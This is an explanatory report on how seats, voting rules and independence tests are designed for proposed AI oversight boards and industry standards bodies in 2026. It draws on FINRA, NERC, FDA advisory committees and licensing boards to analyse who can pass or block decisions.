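# Composition and Allocation of Seats on AI Oversight Boards and Multi-Developer Governance Bodies

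## What these bodies are and what a seat gives its holder

AI oversight bodies review the decisions of companies building advanced AI, grant or refuse them permission to act, or write common rules for them. Some are attached to one company, some belong to a government, and some are run jointly by several developers. Each acts through a board or council with a limited number of seats. The way founders divide the seats, count votes and choose members affects whose objections can stop a decision and whether outsiders have any reason to trust the result. This became a practical matter in 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards body and six companies signed a White House accord under which each should have an independent committee of directors oversee its safety audits.

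*Oversight board* here means a standing group whose members review, and sometimes bind, the decisions of an AI developer. Examples are Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect company directors. A *licensing council* is a public body that grants, refuses or certifies permission to develop, deploy or audit AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar body, an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with power to block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The category also includes the arrangement proposed in California's bill SB 813, under which the state would approve private certifiers of AI systems.

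A *multi-developer body* is an organisation through which several AI developers set or enforce common rules. The existing example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised shared safety research and a public library of technical solutions. Although the Forum was fairly loose, its founders planned more than one kind of seat. Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* describes plans for an executive board and a working group to lead the effort, and an Advisory Board of people from varied backgrounds to "help guide its strategy and priorities". Such advisers ordinarily take part in discussions but do not vote.

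### How a self-regulatory organization works

Most of the American plans of 2026 borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organization* (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the oversight of a government agency, here called the *supervisor*. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

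Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, identifies three important features of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Membership is compulsory, so a firm cannot escape the rules by staying out. The industry funds the SRO, which lets it hire people a government agency could not afford (Thomas puts a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year). The supervisor can direct the SRO or veto what it does. The SRO proposes rules, which bind every member with the force of law once the supervisor approves them. A member that disputes a penalty can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

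Under the American private nondelegation doctrine, an SRO's rules cannot take effect without its supervisor's approval, and some courts have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to edit them. The SEC already has that power, though it rarely uses it. A private body with no supervisor can therefore hold its members to whatever they have agreed to, but it cannot legally bind a competitor that never joined.

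Thomas, who proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator most of the same advantages, but says it has never done so for a direct regulator and has done so repeatedly for SROs. He also argues that any supervising agency will follow the party in power, because the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president has no such power over a nonprofit board. Any independence the system has would therefore depend on the people on that board, so Thomas calls its composition perhaps "the most consequential design choice".

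### What a seat carries, and the four choices behind it

On the board that Thomas describes, a seat gives its holder considerable power over outcomes but rather little over the agenda. Technical staff draft the rules, and enforcement staff do the testing and audits. The governors, as he calls board members, approve the rules and decide contested cases, but initiate neither. They also vote on who joins the board, and only they can remove a sitting governor.

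Companies can also have influence without a seat. Thomas would let member companies lend staff to the technical committees that draft rules, and would give the companies' safety officers a standing committee with direct access to the board. A developer without a seat could still have an engineer present when staff write the first draft, so seat counts understate the industry's influence on a body like this.

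Four separate decisions lie behind any statement such as "the board has an independent majority", and people often run them together.

Eligibility comes first, meaning which companies are members and who may hold a seat. Thomas would for now admit any entity with a model whose training took at least $10^{26}$ floating point operations (arithmetic steps, which measure scale rather than ability). He says only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would have no votes or seats. He wants the supervisor to control the threshold because membership determines who bears the costs and who votes, and existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

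Another design choice is the number of seats for each group. An *industry member* works for or is chosen by the regulated developers. An *independent member* has no material business tie (as defined in the charter) to any of them. Thomas would give independent members two or three more seats than industry members.

The power a seat gives its holder also depends on the voting rule. Suppose a board has FINRA's present split, which Thomas gives as 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If a decision needs a simple majority of all 22 members, or 12 votes, the public governors can pass it alone, provided they all attend and agree. If it needs two thirds, or 15 votes, they also need three votes from industry. Without gaining a seat, the industry members then have a *blocking minority*, a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one.

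A seat can also give its holder a say in appointments and removals. Thomas would have the member developers elect the industry governors together rather than give each firm a seat. Any candidate for the board would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the winner. He proposes this because he thinks independents should be people the industry respects. With ten industry governors, however, five could block any independent candidate by withholding their support, even though all ten together could not pass a rule. Whether this is a sensible safeguard or a way for industry to gain undue influence depends on how often the industry governors would use it, which can't be determined from the seat count.

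### How the plans of 2026 developed

The idea gained momentum because of Washington's improvised handling of two model releases in June. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure, according to Axios, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks. Also in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal governance of AI, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure.

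On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body modelled on FINRA, funded by industry and backed by government, with a majority of independent members on its board. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous capabilities in cyber attack, biology and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that within a day the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI had endorsed the proposal, as had Elon Musk of xAI in more measured terms.

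Amodei agreed on the direction but wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block models. Axios treated this as a difference over who holds the authority, but it is also a difference over whether developers have seats at all. Developers in an SRO vote on the rules that bind them, whereas under an agency like the one Amodei described, officials decide and the companies can only comment, lobby or sue.

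According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported within days of the essay that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent frontier AI regulator modeled on FINRA. The regulator would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. For a few weeks, the likely outcome was an SRO in the full sense, supervised by the SEC.

That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller account on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on common standards before the government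 went any further.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

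Rivals and officials immediately objected, mostly to who would be included. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under cover of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly criticized Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let laboratories coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". His objection has some force against a body with three founders and no supervisor, but less against Thomas's design, in which a public agency decides who counts as a member.

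### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). It created no joint board. According to the National Law Review, each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check that they work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and is to ensure the company fixes the problems they find.

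The Accord would give each signatory its own small oversight board, a committee of existing company directors. A seat gives its holder access to audit findings, which has some value because a director who has read a bad report cannot later claim ignorance. The National Law Review notes that the Accord gives the committee no working procedures and doesn't require any particular response if an audit turns up something serious. The Accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding." No agency supervises compliance, there are no penalties, and the companies need not publish the audits.

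After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and would "aim to" have the independent committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### The Standards Authority in December 2026

News coverage up to 4 December 2026 reports no launch, charter or seat plan for the Standards Authority, so any figure for its board is guesswork. The companies' own target date had not yet passed, so the lack of news is not evidence that they have dropped the project.

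Nearly all the detail beyond OpenAI's statement of 15 September comes from a report in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. Stan and 李 both summarise that report, so their articles do not independently confirm it, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified it.

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Accrediting auditors would give a private body the job of a licensing council. The Accord's signatories are to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the Authority, which might accredit auditors, does not yet appear to exist. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or how it would share that work with the federal testing centre,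 then called CAISI. Stan adds that the Authority's enforcement powers "have not been set out".

The founders also had not settled who could be a member. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they might be included later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Thomas would not give an SRO this power, and the Authority, unlike an SRO, would have no supervisor to correct self-serving benchmarks.

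A supervisor seems unlikely to appear soon. In October the White House set up an AI task force whose charter leaves industry as the main vehicle for managing risks, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Thomas had wanted to build the supervising agency around CAISI. By November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that centre had been renamed CAISSI and had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others joined King Charles III in London to launch a set of AI principles, but these are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*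 (2026). Hassabis, the most prominent backer there, gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind.

Most coverage describes the Authority as "modelled on FINRA", which overstates what the plan contains. FINRA's rules are binding because every broker must be a member and the SEC approves the rules. The Authority, as reported, has industry funding, but its membership is still undefined. A developer that disliked a decision could presumably leave, and the threat of leaving would act as an informal veto.

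According to 李, the working group was discussing several people for chief executive or chair, including two former White House technology advisers, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Rice is also an outside participant in the White House task force. For scientific adviser, the group had considered Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing centre. Nobody had yet approached some of these candidates. Three companies were thus considering candidates before they had settled which other companies would have a say in the choice.

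## Which groups get seats, and who holds the majority

Most people who know how to build and test a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one, or take money from one, so anyone choosing an oversight board's members has to trade knowledge against independence. The balance depends on which groups get seats and whether any group can win a vote alone.

### What each group brings

Developers know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as what a safety test costs to run or how quickly users get round a safeguard. In *The Last Vote*, a proposal for democratic oversight of language models, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) say that industry understands competitive pressures and implementation costs that regulators often don't. Industry members have an obvious bias against rules that cost their employers money. But a large developer may also favour a strict rule that it already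 meets and a smaller rival can't afford, so industry support for strict rules doesn't always reflect concern for safety.

Independent experts can check a developer's claims and have no product of their own to defend. In AI, however, many of them rely on developers for grants, computing time or early access to models, and some will later want to work for one. They may also treat disputes about how much risk is acceptable as technical questions, a bias that conflict-of-interest forms would not reveal. Sahoo and Chhawacharia use "expertocracy" for arrangements that favour technical expertise and consult everyone else only symbolically.

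Open-source developers publish models for anyone to download and modify, so they know what happens to a model once its maker has lost control of it. Without them, a board could write a rule that no open developer could obey, such as a duty to withdraw an unsafe model. They also have an interest in securing exemptions. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asked for open-source representatives on the board, whereas Thomas would exclude companies that deploy open models from the SRO and have the supervisor write their rules. A large company that sells its best models and gives away smaller ones could claim an open-source seat, which would give industry a vote that the charter does not count as industry's.

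Civil society groups can raise objections that no company has a reason to raise. But these groups answer to their donors and their cause, and a donor may own shares in a developer.

People harmed by AI systems can describe harms that audits and simulations miss. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that consulting them is not enough. They want representatives of people under surveillance to have as much decision-making power as the technical experts and ethicists on a body that rules on surveillance systems. Finding someone entitled to speak for such a group is difficult, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that the methods are unclear. It is even harder for a general-purpose model, which affects nearly everybody.

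The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the power grid's self-regulatory organisation, has a membership category for small customers that is open to consumer advocates and similar organisations. The bylaws in NERC's *Petition for Approval of the Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) exclude from this category anyone who has sold grid-reliability products or services to the industry in the past twelve months. This keeps industry consultants out of the customers' seats, but meeting the requirement doesn't show that the advocates represent customers well.

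### Three ways to place the majority

FINRA's board includes both industry governors and independent members, whom it calls public governors. Its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members, made up of ten industry governors, 11 to 14 public governors and FINRA's chief executive.

The 12-to-10 split that Thomas gave in July 2026 matches what FINRA reported in September 2024, but it leaves out the chief executive and is no longer current. FINRA now lists 11 public governors, down from 13 on an older version of its board page. They still outnumber the industry governors, but they are exactly half of the board. If all 22 members vote, a decision needs 12 votes, so the public governors can no longer carry one without the chief executive or someone from industry.

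Some of the public governors have worked in the industry, regulated it or represented its customers. They include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, two former heads of the SEC's trading and markets division, and the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund, which is a customer of the industry. An industry governor, Scott Curtis of Raymond James, has chaired the board since February 2025, and FINRA announced in July 2026 that the board had re-elected him. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complained in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry had "substantial control" over FINRA's operations. The board then had 13 public governors and ten industry governors, a wider margin than it has now.

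NERC has nobody from the industry on its board. Ten of the eleven trustees are independent, and the eleventh is NERC's president. The chairman and vice chairman must be independent.

The industry instead has seats on a Member Representatives Committee. Ten sectors send two representatives each. Eight are made up of utilities, generators, electricity marketers and grid operators, and the other two are large and small customers. State governments have two votes. The committee's chairman and vice chairman, who stop representing their sectors when they take office, have one each. That makes 24 votes, not counting any extra Canadian members the bylaws may require. A company and its affiliates count as one member, so a holding company can't gain influence by enrolling every subsidiary.

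This committee advises on the budget, votes on changes to the bylaws and elects the independent trustees. Electing a trustee takes two thirds of the committee, or 16 of 24 votes, and the eight industry sectors together hold exactly 16. If they all agree, they can elect a trustee over the objections of every customer and state representative, and nine of their votes are enough to block a candidate. NERC limits this power by letting only a nominating committee put names forward. An independent trustee chairs the nominating committee, and trustees seeking re-election that year can't serve on it. A trustee who wants another term still needs votes from the companies that NERC regulates.

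The third model, a board with an industry majority, is likely when developers set up a body themselves and no law makes them join. A company that is free to leave has little reason to accept a board on which outsiders can outvote it. The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned a board of this kind, with outsiders only as advisers. Industry also has most of the votes on NERC's committee, but that committee does not run the organisation.

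On a hypothetical AI board with seven industry members and four independents, the industry members could adopt any rule they liked by simple majority, and the independents could only object or resign. If the charter required two thirds, or eight votes, the industry members would need at least one independent's vote.

The table assumes that every member attends, that the chief executive votes like anyone else, and that a simple majority decides.

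| Board | Independent | Industry | Chief executive | Votes needed | Can independents win alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, older board | 13 | 10 | 1 | 13 of 24 | Yes, with none to spare |
| FINRA, September 2024 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 12 of 23 | Yes, with none to spare |
| FINRA, 2026 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 12 of 22 | No, one short |
| NERC | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 of 11 | Yes, with four to spare |
| Invented industry-majority board | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 of 11 | No, two short |

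### What the AI proposals would do

The claim that Hassabis proposed an independent majority comes from Axios, which interviewed him. Axios described a board "stacked with Turing Award winners" (computing's most prestigious prize) and other credentialed experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open source. In his essay, Hassabis asked only for a board that includes "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", without giving numbers or mentioning a majority. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, could only presume that developers would have seats too.

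A Turing Award is rather poor evidence of independence, though it is good evidence of scientific ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 prize for their work on neural networks. Hinton spent at least ten years at Google, and LeCun spent at least ten at Meta. The winners also might not like the plan. Kahn reported that Bengio said a voluntary scheme needs a clear route to a mandatory one and called for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

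Thomas disagrees with Hassabis about the role of governors. Thomas's governors would leave drafting and testing to staff, so he looks for judgment, political sense and skill at adversarial oversight. His model is the activist investor, who buys into a company to force changes on its managers. Governors would need to be fluent in AI but not eminent in it. This is persuasive if the staff are strong and independent. But if they rely heavily on engineers lent by developers, a board of shrewd generalists might not notice what a draft rule leaves out, and a couple of members with deep technical knowledge would be worth having.

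Thomas gives independents a margin of two or three seats over industry. With 12 independents and 10 industry governors, one independent who sides with industry produces an 11–11 tie and the rule fails. With 13 and 10, the independents can lose one vote and still win 12–11. If two defect, they lose on either board. This assumes that the industry governors vote together, and Thomas warns of blocs based on cross-ownership. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic. He also expects independents to resist a supervisor with political motives, a danger that a purely anti-industry board might overlook.

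Thomas's margin would probably not apply from the start, because he accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat for a transitional period. The statute he proposes would end that arrangement once membership passes a set size. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with an exemption from antitrust liability. This early version of the body could write the first testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow them. Thomas does not say how many independents this early body should have.

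Academic schemes tend to start with categories of people and treat developers as one category among several. Sahoo and Chhawacharia name seven: technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners. If each group had one seat, industry would have one vote in seven. Many technical practitioners would come from developers, though, which could give industry a second vote. The groups' powers would grow with the risk, from hearings and public comment for low-risk uses of AI, to citizen panels for medium-risk uses, to joint decisions for high-risk uses, in which groups could have vetoes. If all seven had a veto, any one could stop a high-risk system, so it would hardly matter who held the majority.

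Sahoo and colleagues, who are concerned with military and surveillance uses of AI research, include no developers in their sample committee. They imagine a research funder requiring universities to set up a committee with at least two faculty members, one ethicist or policy expert and two representatives of communities that the research might affect. They say that community objections should be able to block a project. At the committee's minimum size, however, the other three members could outvote the two community representatives, so the committee would need a separate veto for community objections.

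Sahoo and colleagues use the institutional review board as their precedent. Such a board must approve medical research on human subjects before it begins. These boards include scientists, ethicists, lawyers and community representatives, and their decisions bind the researchers. Sahoo and colleagues concede that an underfunded board can miss harms or come under the influence of its host institution.

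### Who counts as independent

Whether a board has an independent majority depends on how its rules define "independent". Under FINRA's *Article I Definitions*, people count as industry if they are officers, directors or employees of a brokerage, or were within the past year, except for independent directors. A public governor must fall outside that group and have no "material business relationship" with a brokerage or a self-regulatory organization, but the definitions do not explain what "material" means.

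NERC's test has no waiting period but covers more kinds of ties. A trustee can't work for a company that is subject to its standards, or for anyone people would reasonably see as having a direct financial interest in the board's decisions. A trustee also can't have any other relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. New trustees have ten days to resign from a conflicting job and sixty days to end a conflicting financial interest. Until they do, they must stay out of matters involving the company concerned.

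Suppose a researcher left an AI developer fourteen months ago and still owns shares in it. FINRA's one-year limit has passed. FINRA presumes that a shareholder controls a company only at 20% of the voting stock, far more than an ordinary employee would own, so her eligibility depends on whether owning shares is a "business relationship". NERC's rule would let her serve even if she had left last week, but she would presumably have to sell her shares within sixty days. That may be impossible if the developer is a private company that restricts sales. Recusing herself until she sells would not help much, because a body that regulates only a few developers makes few decisions that don't affect her shares. A sensible charter could combine FINRA's waiting period with NERC's forced sale, and set a longer deadline for shares that have no open market.

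The Trump administration has been stricter than either body. Kahn reports that it replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. A board that applied the same test would exclude many of the people who have helped build a frontier model.

An academic with a grant from a developer is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the charter measures. If a professor's laboratory spends $2 million a year and $500,000 of that comes from a developer, the grant is 25% of the laboratory's budget. But it may pay none of the professor's salary, and it is 0.05% of the income of a university that takes in $1 billion. FINRA's wording leaves open whether a research grant counts as "business". NERC's clause about interference with independent judgment could cover the grant, but someone would have to decide that the professor's judgment was at risk, and colleagues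 may find that awkward. It would be simpler for an AI charter to count money, computing time and privileged access to models at the level of the laboratory, because the laboratory's work would suffer if it lost them.

The amount is easier to measure when developers pay an auditor. Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, has used a numerical test for directors who provide professional services to people in the brokerage business. The tie counts if those services bring in 20% or more of the director's professional revenue, or of the revenue of the director's firm. Under a percentage test in AI, a partner in a giant accounting firm could pass with millions of dollars in fees from developers, while the head of a small specialist evaluator would fail over one modest contract. The charter would also have to add together the fees from all developers. Otherwise, an auditor that earned 6% of its revenue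 from each of five developers would pass five separate tests, although 30% of its revenue came from the companies it was supposed to judge.

Someone also has to decide whether members still fit their category after they are appointed. At FINRA, the remaining governors, including those from industry, decide this by majority vote, and a governor who they find no longer fits loses the seat immediately.

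### Whether developers should have seats at all

The strongest reason to seat developers is their knowledge of the technology, but a board can get that knowledge without giving them votes. NERC's trustees hear from the industry through its committee, and Thomas's own plan also provides for engineers on loan and a standing committee of safety officers. Giving developers votes adds something only when the board has to choose between drafts and the independent members can't tell which would work. That may happen fairly often in AI, where test methods change within months, but it is less likely if some of the independent members have built AI systems themselves.

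Another argument is speed, since Thomas expects an industry body to write rules faster than a government agency would. He adds that, left alone, its best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises NERC, can order it to propose a standard on a particular subject but can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. Thomas would let the AI supervisor set a deadline and impose its own rule if the SRO did not respond adequately. If he is right, the speed comes partly from the threat that the supervisor will step in, and a body with industry seats and no supervisor, such as the planned Standards Authority, would have less reason to hurry.

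Giving companies seats may also make them more willing to comply. This matters for a voluntary body, because a seat is one of the few things it can offer developers in return for staying. It matters much less where the law requires compliance. NERC's reliability standards, for example, bind the companies that own and run the grid whether or not they join NERC.

One objection to all this is that developers would be writing their own rules. FINRA's record partly supports it. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's repeated complaint that FINRA favours the firms that fund it, and a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find occasional fines cheaper than compliance. He also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it, but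 it advises law firms in securities cases, so it is not neutral. These complaints also don't prove that the industry's seats are to blame, because FINRA depends on the industry for its income too.

Thomas would handle funding separately, through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. But Google and Microsoft are large suppliers of computing power as well as developers, which limits how much this would help. He also answers that developers want their rivals to face scrutiny. Any given rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one member should usually want it enforced. This rivalry could well stop the board from favouring one developer over another, but it gives no protection when all the developers would gain from the same weak rule.

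## Evidence that membership changes a board's decisions

Both sides of the argument over industry seats assume that a board with different members would reach different decisions. The cleanest test would be to assign members at random and compare the results, but presidents, agencies and companies choose people whose views they already know something about. If members with industry ties vote for the industry, the ties may have influenced them, or the industry may have formed ties with people who already agreed with it. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in other fields, with mixed success. Nobody appears to have done so for AI boards, although one campaign group has counted the people who write Europe's AI standards.

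### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Some experts have financial ties to the company seeking approval or to its competitors. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compares their votes with those of members who had no ties. The data cover 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

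Members whose only ties were to the sponsor voted in its favor more often. She reports the difference as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a yes vote for members with and without ties. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The ranges in the table are approximations based on her odds ratios and p-values.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range | Chance of a pro-sponsor vote, if an untied member's is 50% |
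|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.75 | 54% |
| Sponsor's advisory boards only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 83% |

Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties to the sponsor are associated with bias and that ties to several competing firms are not. The first conclusion is better supported. The range for members with several ties includes 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the sponsor, so the two groups could be equally biased. The advisory-board result is large but imprecise.

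Selection could explain some of the effect, since a company looking for advisers will prefer specialists who already think well of its drug. Excluding people with ties removes favourable votes whether the cause is selection or money. Making them sell their shares or give up their fees helps only if the money was affecting their judgment, so a forced-sale rule like NERC's depends on an assumption that a ban does not.

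A biased vote also may not change the committee's recommendation. Researchers at the consumer group Public Citizen, led by Peter Lurie, studied 221 FDA meetings between 2001 and 2004. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that they found only a "weak relationship" between some kinds of conflict of interest and voting, and that excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes.

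A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. Take a committee of 13 where each of the other 12 members is equally likely to vote yes or no. Those 12 split 6–6 about 23% of the time, and the thirteenth vote decides the result only in those cases. Making that member ten percentage points more likely to vote yes therefore changes the result in roughly 2% of votes. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), the median share of people with a reported conflict at a meeting was about 13%, which would be one or two members of this committee. The FDA can also reject the committee's advice.

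An AI board with industry seats would have many more conflicted members. If ten industry governors were each ten percentage points more likely to favour a weak rule, they would add one vote for it on average, enough to change a close result. Their bias would probably be larger, because an employee depends on a developer much more than a professor with a consulting fee does, but the FDA data cannot show how much larger.

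The FDA study's contrast between members with one financial tie and members with several applies to only some of an AI board's decisions. When the board is judging one developer's model, an expert paid by that developer and two of its rivals has reasons to favor the model and reasons to oppose it. But competing ties, like rivalry among industry members, give no protection against a weak rule that suits every developer, so a charter should not use the study as grounds for leniency toward members with several ties.

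Members who represent the public can have ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the sponsor itself. Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meetings. The study did not test whether representatives with these ties voted differently, so it shows a gap in the FDA's rules but not a bias. An AI board that reserves seats for civil society would leave the same gap if its independence test covered members' own income but not donations to their organisations.

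### When a balance rule changes who is appointed

A charter can require a mix of members, but whoever makes the appointments may be able to satisfy the rule with friendly candidates. More than half of the US government's multimember agencies have a party-balance rule, which usually limits each party to a bare majority of the seats. Sceptics long suspected that a Democratic president would meet the rule by appointing liberal Republicans, and that a Republican president would appoint conservative Democrats.

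Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, studied 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each person's ideology from campaign donations, on a scale from about −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), and compared each president's appointees from his own party with those from the other party. The average gap was 0.795 points under Carter and about the same under Reagan, then grew to 1.622 under Clinton and 1.917 under Obama. The Carter figure is based on only 20 people and could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6, but the growth over the whole period is clear.

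Feinstein and Hemel considered two explanations. The first is that the Senate, which confirms appointees, insists on genuine members of the other party. If so, the gap should widen when the president's opponents control the Senate, but Feinstein and Hemel found no such pattern. The second is that as the parties became more uniform, presidents had fewer sympathetic members of the other party to appoint, because there were fewer liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. The timing fits this explanation better.

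The study leaves out the 20% of appointees for whom the researchers found no donation record, and donations are an imperfect guide to what people believe. More importantly, it measures who sat on the commissions, not what they decided, and Feinstein and Hemel say they cannot tell whether mixed commissions work better. They do cite an unpublished 2007 paper by Daniel Ho on the Federal Communications Commission. It found that a commissioner's party strongly predicted votes even after allowing for which party's president had made the appointment, so the mix of members mattered for votes on that commission, at least.

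The finding about supply is the most useful one for AI because a party-balance rule worked once party labels reliably indicated people's views, and the label "independent AI expert" is a much less reliable guide. Some independent researchers think developers are taking reckless risks, while others think the dangers are exaggerated. Both groups meet any ordinary definition of independence, so someone who wanted a compliant board could fill every independent seat from the second group without breaking a rule, much as Carter could find moderate Republicans.

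### Licensing boards and the Dental Examiners ruling

In most American licensed occupations, practitioners regulate themselves through state boards. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examines the statutes behind all 1,790 of these boards. For 1,515 boards (85%), the law requires a majority of members to hold a licence that the board issues. Some boards license several occupations, and 1,239 boards (69%) must have a majority from a single licensed occupation.

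She then read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than eighty boards and found that practitioners controlled meetings more often than the statutes suggested. Public seats stayed empty for years, and public members missed meetings. Maine's radiologic technology board should have had four licensees among nine members, but five vacancies left it with three licensees among four. Voting restrictions had a similar effect on Arkansas's acupuncture board, where one member who was not an acupuncturist could not vote, which gave the acupuncturists a voting majority.

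These minutes were not a random sample, so they can't show how common the problem is nationally. Allensworth also did not compare the decisions of practitioner-controlled boards with those of other boards. She cites an estimate that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year, but that figure covers all licensing, and nobody knows how much of the cost would disappear if the public held more seats.

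Allensworth's point about attendance applies almost unchanged to AI boards because it is arithmetic. If two of FINRA's 11 public governors missed a meeting, the ten industry governors would outnumber the public governors present. Industry members may well attend more reliably, since attending is part of their paid work. Allensworth recommends that states set quorum and voting rules in statute, and an AI board's charter could likewise require a minimum number of independent members to be present for any vote.

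The Supreme Court had already given states a reason to care about these majorities. Federal antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, but it exempts the actions of state governments, and licensing boards had relied on this exemption. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court considered a board with a majority of practising dentists that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The Court held that when "a controlling number of decisionmakers are active market participants" in the occupation a board regulates, the board keeps the exemption only if the state actively supervises it.

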